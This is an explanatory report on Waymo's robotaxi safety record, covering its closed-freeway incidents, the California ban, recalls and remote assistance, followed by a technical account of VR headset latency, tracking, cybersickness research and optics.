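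The problem recurred that autumn despite the repair. In its account of the next recall filing, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

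On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway testing with a trained person at the wheel.

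Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. They covered all its driverless vehicles, which numbered 4,488 according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no finished remedy. The other concerned a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer told it to, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and pulled out into another vehicle. Waymo had finished updating its cars to address that problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

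Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the state regards them as a pattern that earlier corrections had not stopped. The counts support the state's view, since the June filing lists 13 incursions over 38 days in spring and the later one lists 11 over 40 days in autumn. But Waymo expanded its Californian service area in August, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate per mile fell without freeway mileage for the two periods.

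### Safer on average, and wrong about a traffic cone

Many human crashes happen because drivers are drunk, tired, distracted or driving too fast. Computers avoid these causes, which probably explains much of the difference in crashes at junctions. Human drivers rarely crash because they misunderstand the purpose of a row of traffic cones.

The recall filings suggest that the cars often detect a hazard but respond to it badly. The car in the flood had detected the water. The cars at the school buses had stopped for them, but then gave more weight to getting out of the way. Some of the cars on the freeway were avoiding other hazards. In each case the software misjudged which of two considerations mattered more. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco makes a similar point in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), saying that the cars judge the road with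 great sophistication but often miss the context.

A driverless service can make many such mistakes and still have a better average safety record than human drivers. Suppose that each of the 12 cited school-bus violations and the 13 freeway incursions in the June filing had injured somebody, and that all 25 counted in Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Its reduction in injury crashes would have fallen from 82% to 80%. If each had caused a serious injury or a death, the reduction in serious crashes would have fallen from 95% to 52%. The cars would still have done better than human drivers on both measures, but few people would have accepted a service that hit 25 schoolchildren and road workers in the same two ways.

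The mistakes are also less independent than human ones. When one driver misreads a closed lane, the next driver usually gets it right. Waymo's cars share their software, so seven of them made mistakes on one day in May. A rare situation that affects a whole district, such as a flood or a power cut, can make many cars fail at once.

Waymo relies mainly on its cars' average safety, rather than their worst behaviour, to argue that they should be allowed to operate. It argues that its crash rates could not be so low unless the cars handled most of the difficult situations people face. It also cites a RAND modelling study to argue against waiting for a perfect car. The study found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the first publicised school-bus violation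 an "edge case", and has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi.

Koopman objects to that use of "edge case", arguing that it doesn't matter whether people find a situation rare if the car's training did not prepare it for that situation. He regards a dangerous error as a safety failure even when it hurts nobody, because as a fleet grows, such errors will eventually hurt someone. He wants companies to fix these problems the first time they see them instead of waiting for an embarrassing news story, and he welcomed California's ban as firmer action than regulators had taken before.

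Teoh and colleagues, outside researchers who accept Waymo's numbers, write that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a deployment "safe", since the human average includes impaired and aggressive drivers. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that self-driving cars should meet a higher standard.

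Waymo's average safety record is a good reason to let the service operate. By the company's figures, human drivers would have had more than 800 additional injury crashes over the same city miles, and banning the cars because of the school bus failures would give up that benefit. But an average over city streets doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison. It also doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place when the company could avoid the situation, for example by keeping cars off certain roads at certain hours.

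California's order roughly followed this logic by closing the freeways to the cars and leaving the streets open. Some passengers will make the same freeway trips with human drivers, and nobody can yet calculate how much harm that will do. The order also hurts Waymo's business. Koopman points out that airport trips depend on freeways and are a large part of what the company could earn.

### How remote assistance works, and where it fails

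When a Waymo cannot confidently identify something its sensors detect, it can request remote assistance from a person in an operations centre. That person answers the car's question or suggests what to do, but does not normally steer, and the car continues to drive itself. Koopman thinks that, except in very restricted conditions, robotaxis could not currently operate without this help.

1. **The car has to know that it needs help.** Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. A car that does not recognise a construction zone has no reason to ask about it.
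2. **The helper has to understand the scene.** A live camera view may not be enough. The important fact may be a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back, or whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit.
3. **The helper needs time and enough control.** Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds. At 65 mph a car covers more than a third of a mile in 20 seconds. Even a helper who understands the problem may not be allowed to move the car remotely.
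4. **The helper has to be right.** If the car asks because it can't tell whether a light is red, it can't catch a wrong answer.

If each of these worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would fail about once in 25 attempts.

A remote helper's mistake led a Waymo to pass a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the car had correctly stopped. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was picking up pupils with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a helper in Novi, Michigan, who answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

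Five human drivers passed the same stopped bus, and nobody was hurt. But Waymo's updated software had left the decision to a person, who got it wrong. Retraining the software to recognise school buses would not have prevented this violation unless it also raised the software's confidence enough for it to decide without a person.

Companies disclose little about how many helpers they employ. Cruise, which has since closed, said in November 2023 that it had about one helper for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The two companies may not have counted the same jobs, since a fleet also needs people to deal with passengers, emergency services and stranded cars.

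Assuming a helper costs $40 an hour, Waymo's ratio of helpers to cars adds less than a dollar to each car's hourly cost, compared with $40 for a driver in every car. Cruise's ratio would add $2 to $2.70. Reducing the number of helpers further would therefore save Waymo little, unless fares fell a lot.

Surges in requests for help are harder to staff for. If one car in 100 needs help at any moment, a fleet of 3,000 cars keeps 30 helpers busy, so 70 helpers are more than enough. If a power cut leaves one car in five needing help at once, the fleet needs 600. A company can keep hundreds of people on standby for a rare emergency, accept that cars will block the streets, or make the cars less dependent on helpers' answers. Koopman urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes as well.

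Waymo says its cars are autonomous even though they sometimes request guidance from a person, and that an independent audit found its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The usual engineering standard supports calling the cars autonomous, because a car qualifies if it does all the driving within set conditions and can stop safely without a person taking over. Koopman calls the service a hybrid of computer and human driver, and rejects the idea that the helpers only give optional advice.

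Both descriptions fit. Waymo's cars are well past the supervised stage, because nobody has to watch each one all the time. But they achieve their low crash rate with the support of human helpers, and public data don't show how much worse the cars would do alone. Teoh and colleagues criticize federal crash reports for not distinguishing a helper who gave advice from one who controlled the vehicle.

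### Tesla and the Chinese services

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company whose driverless crash rate outsiders can calculate. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The crashes serious enough to count in the IIHS study included 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but nobody can tell which company's cars were safest without mileage for all three.

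Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, too late for that study. It started with a small number of cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides without one. An attentive employee can prevent crashes, so the crash record from rides with an employee on board can make a poor system look good. A fair comparison with Waymo would need crashes and miles from only Tesla's fully driverless trips, on similar streets.

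The largest Chinese services operate closer to Waymo's scale. Baidu's Apollo Go reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in late October 2025. Waymo was then giving "hundreds of thousands" a week, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*. Pony AI had 961 robotaxis in November 2025, a little under a third of the number Waymo recalled that autumn over the school bus software fault.

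Ride counts and fleet sizes are evidence that these companies can run a service and find passengers, but they are very weak evidence of safety. Researchers can't repeat the IIHS comparison in China because American reporting rules don't apply there. The strongest evidence that driverless cars can crash less often than human drivers therefore comes from one company's driving on surface streets in five American cities where it rarely snows.

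## Virtual reality headsets: delay, tracking and motion sickness

When someone wearing a virtual reality headset turns their head, the image updates to match, but always slightly late. Engineers call this delay motion-to-photon latency, because it runs from the movement of the head to the matching light from the display. If the delay is too long, the virtual world seems to swim and many wearers feel ill.

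### From a ceiling-mounted arm to a phone screen

Ivan Sutherland, a computer scientist then at Harvard, built the first stereoscopic headset, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sutherland Head-Mounted Three-Dimensional Display*. *A head-mounted three dimensional display* (Sutherland, 1968) describes glowing wire-frame shapes that seemed to hang in the real room. Half-silvered mirrors overlaid images from two tiny cathode ray tubes on 40 degrees of the wearer's view. No general-purpose computer could draw the images fast enough, so the team built special circuits that could redraw 3,000 lines 30 times a second.

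The wearer could turn all the way around and move within a space six feet across and three feet high. A heavy, uncomfortable mechanical arm hanging from the ceiling measured the head's position. Sutherland also tried an ultrasonic sensor, but in an early trial its accumulated errors spoiled the picture within a few minutes.

Companies tried to sell virtual reality in the 1990s. Virtuality made arcade machines, Sega announced a home headset and cancelled it, and Nintendo dropped its Virtual Boy within about a year of its 1995 launch. The Virtual Boy showed red images in a viewer on a stand and did not track the head. Systems that did track the head had coarse screens, simple graphics and long delays. Steve LaValle, who worked on head tracking at the headset company Oculus, wrote in *The Latent Power of Prediction* that researchers in the 1990s commonly cited 60 milliseconds (ms) as the longest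 acceptable delay, while most people now agree that a delay has to be below 20 ms to go unnoticed. Most developers gave up because the hardware "just wasn't ready", as a contributor to Slashdot's *Carmack On VR Latency* (2013) put it.

By 2012 the phone industry had made the parts needed for a headset cheap. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, built a prototype from a small flat screen and simple magnifying lenses. The lenses spread the picture over a much wider view than earlier affordable headsets had offered, and software warped the picture in advance to cancel the lenses' distortion. Phones had also created a market for tiny gyroscopes, which could measure the head's rotation 1,000 times a second.

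The prototype was far from a finished product. The first development kit, released in 2013, had a typical delay of 30 to 50 ms. It tracked rotation but not side-to-side movement, so a player could not peek round a corner. Abrash, who was then researching virtual reality at the games company Valve, pointed out this limitation in a talk that year.

In a second talk, in January 2014, Abrash listed what Valve had found necessary for people to feel that they were somewhere else. The view had to be at least 80 degrees wide, the delay about 20 ms, and the tracking accurate to a millimetre and a quarter of a degree. One poor element was enough to ruin the effect. Valve's prototype met all of these requirements, but only in a room covered with markers for its tracking system. Abrash predicted a consumer headset of this quality within two years. The Oculus Rift and HTC Vive went on sale in spring 2016,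 a few months later than he had predicted.

Consumers waited 48 years after Sutherland's paper but only about four after Luckey's prototype. Much of the longer wait was for cheap screens, sensors and graphics chips, which other industries developed for their own purposes.

### Where the delay comes from

The error in the image depends on how fast the head is turning:

image error = head speed × delay

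Abrash describes 100 degrees per second as a leisurely head turn. At that speed, a delay of 50 ms puts the image 5 degrees out of place, which is about 17 cm for an object two metres away. A delay of 20 ms puts it 2 degrees out, or about 7 cm at the same distance.

The delay builds up in stages. Sensors measure the movement, software estimates the head's new position and updates the scene, the graphics chip draws a frame, and the display receives the frame and shows it. The table compares the games programmer John Carmack's 2013 figures for an ordinary computer game, from *Latency mitigation strategies*, with typical figures for a wireless headset, from *AI Enabled 6G for Semantic Metaverse* (2025).

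| Stage | PC game at 60 frames a second, 2013 | Wireless headset, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | Up to 8 ms | 0.5–2 ms |
| Estimating position and updating the scene | 16 ms | 1–3 ms |
| Preparing and drawing the frame | 32 ms | 2–10 ms |
| Sending the frame to the display | Up to 16 ms | 5–10 ms or more |

The screen then added its own delay. A good liquid-crystal panel took about 10 ms to change, and some televisions stored three or more frames before showing them, which added another 50 ms. Carmack found that the total delay could exceed 100 ms.

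Much of this delay came from how engineers had arranged the parts. Games overlap the stages to draw more frames per second, but each overlap can add a whole frame of delay. Carmack showed that a gaming mouse and an old cathode ray monitor could respond in under 4 ms without this buffering.

Published delay figures suggest that much of the improvement in headsets since 2013 has come from hiding the delay rather than shortening it. *Measuring motion-to-photon latency for sensorimotor experiments with virtual reality systems* (Warburton, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports that most studies found delays of 40 to 85 ms for Oculus's second development kit and about 22 ms for the Vive. But *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* (Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, puts most current headsets at 30 to 60 ms, with Apple's Vision Pro as low as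 12 ms. The methods differ, and some of the recent figures are for video from a headset's own cameras, so these numbers do not form a clean trend.

### Hiding the delay

One way is to draw the scene for where the head is about to be. LaValle tested this by turning his head back and forth at up to 240 degrees per second while wearing a Rift. He compared three assumptions about what the head would do next:

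| Assumption | Average (worst) error, 20 ms ahead | Average (worst) error, 40 ms ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The head stops at once | 1.46° (4.78°) | 3.36° (9.69°) |
| It keeps turning at the same speed | 0.19° (0.72°) | 0.57° (1.60°) |
| Its speed keeps changing at the same rate | 0.08° (0.36°) | 0.17° (0.51°) |

The top row shows the errors without prediction, and the largest ones almost exactly equal head speed multiplied by delay. The best method removed about 95% of the average error at both intervals.

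Prediction works only over short intervals. If the head accelerates unexpectedly at a rate α, the error after t seconds is ½αt², so doubling the interval quadruples the error. An unexpected acceleration of 1,000 degrees per second squared causes an error of 0.2 degrees after 20 ms but 3.2 degrees after 80 ms. This is why prediction had a poor reputation in the 1990s, when delays were longer. Prediction also cannot help at the start of a sudden movement because, as Warburton and colleagues explain, the recent sensor readings contain no trend to extend.

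Carmack preferred a technique he called time warping. Just before the display needs the frame, the computer reads the sensors again and shifts the finished picture to match the head's latest direction. On a display running at 60 frames per second, this reduced the delay for head turns from as much as 64 ms to between 2 and 18 ms, without making the graphics chip draw any faster.

Time warping is almost perfect when the head only turns. If the head also moves sideways, parts of the background that were hidden behind nearby objects should come into view, but the computer never drew them, so smears or gaps appear along the objects' edges. Time warping also doesn't shorten the delay after the wearer does something like flip a virtual switch, because the result still has to pass through the full chain.

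The display can also blur an image that is in the right place. When the head turns, the eyes turn the other way to stay on a virtual object, but the lit pixels move with the head. If the pixels stay lit for a sixtieth of a second, a head turn of 120 degrees per second smears each point across 2 degrees of the retina. Abrash calculated that this equals 64 pixels on a display that is 1,280 pixels wide and spans 40 degrees of the wearer's view.

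The remedy is to flash each frame briefly and leave the screen dark the rest of the time. Valve found that its prototype needed flashes of 3 ms or less, which cut the smear to about a third of a degree. Such short flashes flicker badly at 60 a second, so Valve raised the rate to 95. The first consumer Rift lit its screen for 2 ms of each 11.1 ms frame. A side effect of brief flashing is that anything moving quickly relative to the eyes appears as a series of separate images, because there is no smear to join them.

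Penner and colleagues measured how much delay people can detect by asking 30 people to turn their heads and choose the steadier of two scenes, only one of which had a delay. In a purely virtual city, 25 of them could detect a delay of 33.6 ms on average, and the other five could not reliably detect even 60 ms. When virtual spheres hovered above real posts, the average fell to 2.8 ms, because the posts gave people something fixed to compare with. A headset that satisfies most players of virtual games may therefore need to cut its delay to about a twelfth before it can convincingly place objects in a real room.

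Practice can also make people more sensitive to delay. In *Latency perception*, LaValle recalls noticing delays down to about 40 ms on the 2012 prototype. By 2014 he had learned to detect 2 ms by watching a vertical edge while making small, quick turns of the head. Headset developers may therefore keep noticing faults long after most customers have stopped.

### One late frame in a thousand

The developer edition of the Vive runs at 90 frames a second, which gives the computer 11.1 ms to finish each frame (Vlachos, 2015, *Advanced VR Rendering*). If the computer misses that deadline, the display has no new frame to show, and Abrash warned that the visual system notices such errors however brief they are.

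A headset that shows 99.9% of frames on time, a respectable figure for many machines, has a visible fault about every 11 seconds. At 99.99%, there is a fault about every two minutes, and at 99.999%, about every 18 minutes. Watching a two-hour film without a fault would require about 99.9999%.

Late frames often come in bursts, when a scene has too much in it to draw in time, whereas this calculation assumes that they are evenly spaced. An hour at three nines could be perfectly smooth except for 3.6 seconds of continuous stutter. The calculation also assumes that the wearer sees every late frame. With time warping, the headset can shift the previous frame to match the head's new direction and show it again. If the wearer is only looking around a still scene, the fault may be almost invisible, but moving objects and the wearer's virtual hands still freeze for a moment.

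### When the headset loses its place

Gyroscopes measure rotation well, but motion sensors alone cannot track position for long. Software adds up accelerations to get speed, then adds up speeds to get position, and errors accumulate at both steps. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration puts the estimated position off by 5 mm after one second and half a metre after ten.

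Headsets therefore need an outside reference, and most now use cameras mounted on the headset. Software picks out corners and edges in the room, follows them from one picture to the next, and calculates how the headset moved. A camera picture can be 10 to 15 ms old by the time the software processes it, according to VR & AR Wiki, so motion sensors fill in the most recent movement.

This method fails when the cameras have too little to track. In poor light they need longer exposures, which blur the picture whenever the head moves. A blank wall has hardly any corners to track. The headset can rely on its motion sensors briefly, but after a few seconds the virtual room begins to slide or jump.

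Hands are harder to track because they are often out of sight, whether behind the wearer's back, under a table or covered by the other hand. The software then has to estimate the hand's position from its last visible movement and from how fingers usually bend, and the virtual hand may freeze, then jump when the real one reappears. A controller's motion sensors can bridge a short gap, but they aren't available when the wearer uses bare hands.

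Tracking failures depend heavily on the room, so an average failure rate across many homes would be of little use to a particular buyer. The same headset might work all evening in a bright, cluttered living room and fail every few minutes in a dim, bare one. The wearer can often fix the problem by turning on a lamp, but a driverless car has to handle the road as it is.

### Theories and measures of cybersickness

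Gottsacker, Bruder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Lab*, describe three widely cited explanations of cybersickness:

- **Sensory conflict:** The eyes signal one movement and the balance organs in the inner ear signal another.
- **Postural instability:** People become ill when they cannot keep their posture steady for some time.
- **Poison:** The body mistakes the conflict between the senses for a sign of poisoning and reacts to protect itself.

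The poison theory builds on sensory conflict and is an attempt to explain why that conflict would cause nausea. Researchers have linked cybersickness to changes in how people sway, which fits the postural theory. None of the three theories is generally accepted, partly because people's symptoms vary so much.

Most researchers measure cybersickness by asking people how they feel. The Simulator Sickness Questionnaire lists 16 symptoms, including nausea, eye strain and dizziness, and people rate each from none to severe. Researchers add up the ratings, counting some symptoms twice, and multiply the total by 3.74. Someone with about six slight symptoms would score around 28. The usual guidelines class a simulator as a problem if its users average above 20, but they are based on military personnel in flight simulators and may not suit the public.

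The questionnaire takes too long to fill in during a session, so many researchers also ask for a single rating every minute or so. *Slide to Report* (2026) tested a more detailed method, in which 52 people continuously reported specific symptoms while wearing the headset.

### How many people feel ill or stop

*Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays* (Saredakis, Szpak and colleagues, 2020) pooled 55 papers covering 3,016 people. The average sickness score was 28, and across 46 experiments an average of 15.6% of participants left because they felt ill. That may overstate the usual rate, because it leaves out experiments that did not report whether anyone left. The search for papers ended in October 2018, so the headsets are now old.

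Longer sessions make people feel sicker. In the largest study in the collection, by Stanney and colleagues, 960 people moved through a virtual world with a controller for between 15 minutes and an hour. The average sickness score was 20 in the 15-minute group and 32 in the one-hour group, and 13% of participants dropped out.

Current headsets can still make people very ill. Gottsacker and colleagues had 263 owners of Meta's Quest 2, 3 or 3S take a simulated fairground ride at home, seated, that was designed to cause sickness. Every 30 seconds, participants rated their sickness from 0 to 10, where 10 meant severe sickness, such as nausea leading to vomiting. The program stopped the ride if they reached 10. Although most participants were experienced users, 130 (49%) reached 10 within the eight-minute limit, half of them within four minutes.

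Only four people chose to quit during the ride. The share who "stop early" therefore depends greatly on who decides and on whether participants are paid to continue. The most susceptible people may also have stayed away. The researchers warned volunteers that the study would try to make them ill, and of the 912 who completed the first questionnaire, only 381 started the virtual reality program.

Rates are much lower for gentler uses, though most of the studies are small. In *How Early Can You Tell?* (2026), 19 of 22 people completed about 20 minutes of moving around with a controller while their bodies stayed still. In *Exploring the Effects of Olfactory Cues and Ventilation on Teleportation-based Navigation* (2026), one of 24 people withdrew with severe dizziness while using a Quest 2. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%. Mild symptoms are more common, even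 when little is happening. *Virtual Reality experiments in the field* found them in 13 of 53 people who had practised public speaking and looked at a nature scene.

*The Impact of Virtual Reality Content Characteristics on Cybersickness* repeats a common estimate that cybersickness affects 40% to 70% of users. That range is hard to interpret without knowing what users did, for how long, and how ill they had to feel to be counted as affected.

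### Moving while sitting still

Better hardware has greatly reduced the errors that occur when people just look around. Abrash said in 2014 that Valve's demonstrations did not make people sick. In the one he described, the wearer stood on a virtual ledge above a long drop. The scene moved only when the wearer did, so the wearer's eyes and inner ear sensed the same motion.

When someone sits in a chair and uses a controller to glide down a virtual corridor, their eyes signal movement but their inner ear does not. A headset with no delay and perfect tracking would still produce this conflict, and its wide, realistic view might make it worse.

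Saredakis and colleagues list an experiment by Guna and colleagues in which 26 people watched the same action video on three generations of Oculus headset. The average sickness score was 34 on the first development kit, 41 on the second and 36 on the consumer Rift. Individual scores varied widely, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement from the newer hardware, but it showed no sign of a large one.

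How people move through the scene seems to matter more. In the pooled studies, the average score was 32.5 when people moved with a controller and 17.0 when they physically walked, but those studies also differed in other ways, such as the games they used. Christou and Aristidou made a fairer comparison by having 18 people try different ways of moving through the same game. The average score was 36.4 when they steered by pointing and 17.5 when they teleported, jumping straight to a chosen spot without seeing the movement in between.

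Game designers can therefore avoid much of the sickness by letting players walk or teleport, just as a robotaxi company can avoid snow by staying in Phoenix. But this rules out smooth running, flying and fast driving, which many players want. Faster tracking and shorter delays also don't resolve another conflict, between the distance at which the eyes converge and the distance at which they focus.

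## Virtual reality headsets: eye focus, comfort and continued use

When a person looks at something nearby, both eyes turn inwards to point at it (vergence), and the lens in each eye changes shape to bring it into focus (accommodation). *The Statistics of Eye Movements and Binocular Disparities during VR Gaming* explains that nerve links connect the two responses, so turning the eyes inwards also makes them focus nearer. In everyday life these links make both responses faster and more accurate.

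In a headset, the links between turning and focusing the eyes become a hindrance. The eyes must turn towards a virtual object to avoid seeing it double. But to see it sharply, they must focus at the one apparent distance where the headset's lenses place the screen, however near or far the object seems. That distance is usually 1.5 to 2 metres, according to Meta's *Passing the visual Turing test* (2022).

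Opticians measure focus in dioptres, which are one divided by the distance in metres. Stereoscopic viewing is typically comfortable within half a dioptre of the screen's apparent distance, according to *Evaluating the Vergence-Accommodation Conflict in Gaze-Based 3D Target Selection* (2026). A headset focused at two metres (0.5 dioptres) is therefore comfortable for anything from one metre away to the horizon. But a virtual page held 40 cm from the face is at 2.5 dioptres, a mismatch of two dioptres, which is four times the comfortable limit. Most games avoid the problem by keeping the action further away, but this is harder to do for reading or for working on something held in the hands.

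### A two-day test of variable focus

In 2017 researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, tested whether removing this conflict makes people more comfortable. They built Half Dome Zero, a headset that tracks the wearer's eyes and changes its focal distance to match what they are looking at. Sixty-three people used it on two days, once with variable focus and once with the focus fixed, as in an ordinary headset. They wore the same 680-gram headset both times, so its weight cannot explain the difference in comfort.

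With variable focus, people reported less fatigue, nausea and blurred vision. They also read text more easily and were better at identifying small objects, and most preferred variable focus. Meta's account doesn't include the size of these effects. The researchers built the test scene to keep people looking at nearby objects, where the conflict is worst, so the benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary game.

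The experiment also showed that variable focus helped significantly only if software properly corrected the lenses' distortion when the focus changed. The team found this after fixing an error that had switched the correction off.

### Prototypes without a product

When someone wearing a variable-focus headset looks somewhere new, cameras measure where each eye is pointing, software works out the distance at which the two lines of sight meet, and a motor or an electronic lens changes the focus. Changing the focus slightly enlarges or shrinks the picture, as *Perceptual Thresholds for Radial Optic Flow Distortion in Near-Eye Stereoscopic Displays* (2024) explains, so the software has to apply the opposite distortion. It also has to blur objects at other distances, and people notice if the blur looks unnatural.

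Meta's *Half Dome Updates* describes the prototypes that followed. The first Half Dome, which the company showed in 2018, moved its screens mechanically and had a 140-degree field of view. Half Dome 2 was 200 grams lighter but had a narrower field of view. Half Dome 3 had no moving parts. Its six liquid-crystal lenses could each switch between two focal lengths, which gave 2⁶ = 64 focal distances.

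UploadVR's *Facebook's Display Research Lead* reports that Douglas Lanman, who led the research, called the Half Dome 3 prototype "almost ready for primetime" in 2020. He placed it at about level five on a scale adapted from NASA, where level nine is a product shipping at scale. When Facebook announced the prototype in 2019, it told UploadVR that mass production would not happen "any time soon".

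Carmack, by then a consultant to the company, was more doubtful in 2021. *Meta's Cambria (Part 2)* (Guttag, 2021) quotes him warning that slow or inaccurate eye tracking could make the picture blurrier than having no variable focus. Systems that worked well on someone in the lab had run into problems with a broader range of people. Carmack also pointed out that developers can put virtual screens at the headset's fixed focal distance, where variable focus can only make things worse.

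His first objection is about reliability. If a wearer looks at something new three times a second, a headset that chooses the right distance 99% of the time gets the focus wrong about every 33 seconds. At 99.99%, it does so about once an hour. Small errors matter less than these rates imply. For eyes 63 mm apart, an error of one degree in the measured angle between their lines of sight shifts the focus by about 0.28 dioptres, which is within the comfortable range. The errors that spoil the experience are probably larger and rarer, such as those that occur when an eyelid hides part of the pupil.

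In 2023 Meta demonstrated another prototype, Butterscotch Varifocal, which was sharp enough for 20/20 vision but had a view only 50 degrees wide. Meta's *Demo or Die* (2023) warns that the technology may never reach a consumer product. Lanman says some prototypes stay in the lab because they are impractical to mass-produce, some because they depend on other immature technologies, and some because the problem they solve isn't important enough to justify a larger, heavier or more expensive product.

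Commercial headsets still couldn't support natural focusing in 2024, according to *Perceptual Thresholds*. Meta's next headset, announced in September 2026, doesn't seem to change this, since Meta (2026) describes the headset's screens, lenses and battery in detail but doesn't mention variable focus.

Guttag, a display engineer writing about whether Half Dome 3 would become a product, guessed that the "last 10%" can take more than 100 times the effort, though he had no measurements to support that figure. But Meta's team took about two years to go from starting work to a successful user study, and nine years later it still has not turned that work into a headset people can buy. Some of that delay reflects technical difficulty, and some may reflect a decision to prioritize other improvements.

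### Why better headsets are hard to combine

A sharper picture and a wider view both need more pixels. The number of pixels across the view is roughly the number per degree multiplied by the width in degrees, as this comparison shows:

| | Quest 3, on sale in 2026 | Meta VR Glasses, due in 2027 | To match human sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels per degree | About 25 | 37 | 60 to 120 |
| Width of view | About 110° | About 70° | At least 220° |
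| Approximate pixels across | 2,750 | 2,600 | 13,200 to 26,400 |
| Focus | Fixed | No variable focus announced | Any distance |
| Weight | 515 g | About 100 g, plus a pocket unit | |

The Quest 3 figures and the width of view for the new glasses come from Popular Science's *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*. Meta has not published the width, so that number comes from people who tried the glasses. Sixty pixels per degree is enough to show the 20/20 line of an eye chart, but Meta cites Japanese research in which images looked increasingly real up to about 120 pixels per degree.

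If the reported width is right, the new glasses have about as many pixels across as the Quest 3. They are sharper mainly because those pixels cover a narrower view. The narrower view may suit someone watching a film, but it is a disadvantage for someone who wants to feel surrounded by a virtual world.

Doubling the sharpness in both directions means drawing four times as many pixels, which takes more computing power, drains the battery and produces heat beside the wearer's face. A headset can reduce the work by drawing full detail only where the wearer is looking, but then it needs dependable eye tracking. Brighter screens also use more power. The Quest 2 reaches about 100 nits, the standard unit of screen brightness, while researchers who tested a very bright television found that viewers' ideal peak brightness was around 10,000 nits.

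Weight is just as limited. Meta's engineers found that any good system for moving lenses or screens adds 40 to 50 grams, about a tenth of the weight of a Quest 2. The same parts would increase the weight of 100-gram glasses by nearly half. Meta made the new glasses light by moving the processor and battery into a pocket unit connected by a cable. The battery lasts up to three hours when playing video, and the set will cost $1,299.99.

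These trade-offs make headsets different from the systems in the fault model, in which each repair makes the whole system more reliable. An engineer who widens a headset's field of view may have to accept a less sharp image or a heavier headset, even if nothing is faulty.

### What Abrash expected by 2021

Abrash, who had moved from Valve to become chief scientist at Oculus, Facebook's virtual reality company, predicted in 2016 what headsets would be like in five years. Road to VR's *Oculus Chief Scientist Predicts the Next 5 Years of VR Technology* lists his predictions. The table compares the main ones with Meta's consumer headsets in 2021 and with the state of the technology in late 2026.

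| Forecast for 2021 | Meta's headsets in 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels per degree, up from 15 | About 20 | 25 in the Quest 3; 37 in the glasses due in 2027 |
| About 4,000 × 4,000 pixels for each eye | No | 2,160 × 2,160 in Valve's Steam Frame |
| A view 140° wide | Only in prototypes | About 110° in the Quest 3 |
| Variable focus | Only in prototypes | Still none announced by Meta |
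| Full detail only where the wearer looks | No | The Steam Frame does this for streamed pictures |
| No cable to a computer | Yes | Yes |
| Lighter headsets | No | 515 g for the Quest 3, against 470 g for the 2016 Rift |
| Standard hand tracking | Yes, from 2020 | Yes |

Abrash also expected handheld controllers to remain the main way of interacting with virtual worlds, and they did. He called eye tracking his riskiest prediction and said it was "not a solved problem at all" because pupils and eyelids vary so much.

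In 2018 he said his forecasts were "pretty much on track" but about a year late, according to Road to VR's *Oculus Chief Scientist Dives Deep Into the Near Future*. He delayed his forecasts for eye tracking and selective detail by a year. He also thought personalised 3D sound might take longer, since the version he had tried required a 30-minute scan of his ears and a long simulation.

But Abrash thought he had been too cautious about optics, because the Half Dome prototype already had a 140-degree view and variable focus. Meta's headsets have most clearly missed his predictions for these two features. The prototype showed that both were possible, but a product also had to be light, affordable and clear for a wide range of people. Abrash explained one obstacle in the same talk. Pancake lenses, which fold the path of the light to save space, allow either a very wide view or a compact headset,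 but not both.

His 2014 forecast of a good consumer headset was more accurate, because phone makers had already made most of the parts cheap. No industry had done the same for the optics he was counting on in 2016.

### The market in 2026

Headset sales are falling. Omdia's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in 1H26* (2026) estimates that companies shipped 1.9 million headsets and display glasses in the first half of 2026, down from about 3.1 million a year earlier. Display glasses are light eyewear used mostly as a private screen for a phone or games console. Omdia's category shares imply that headset shipments alone fell by nearly half, to about 1.4 million.

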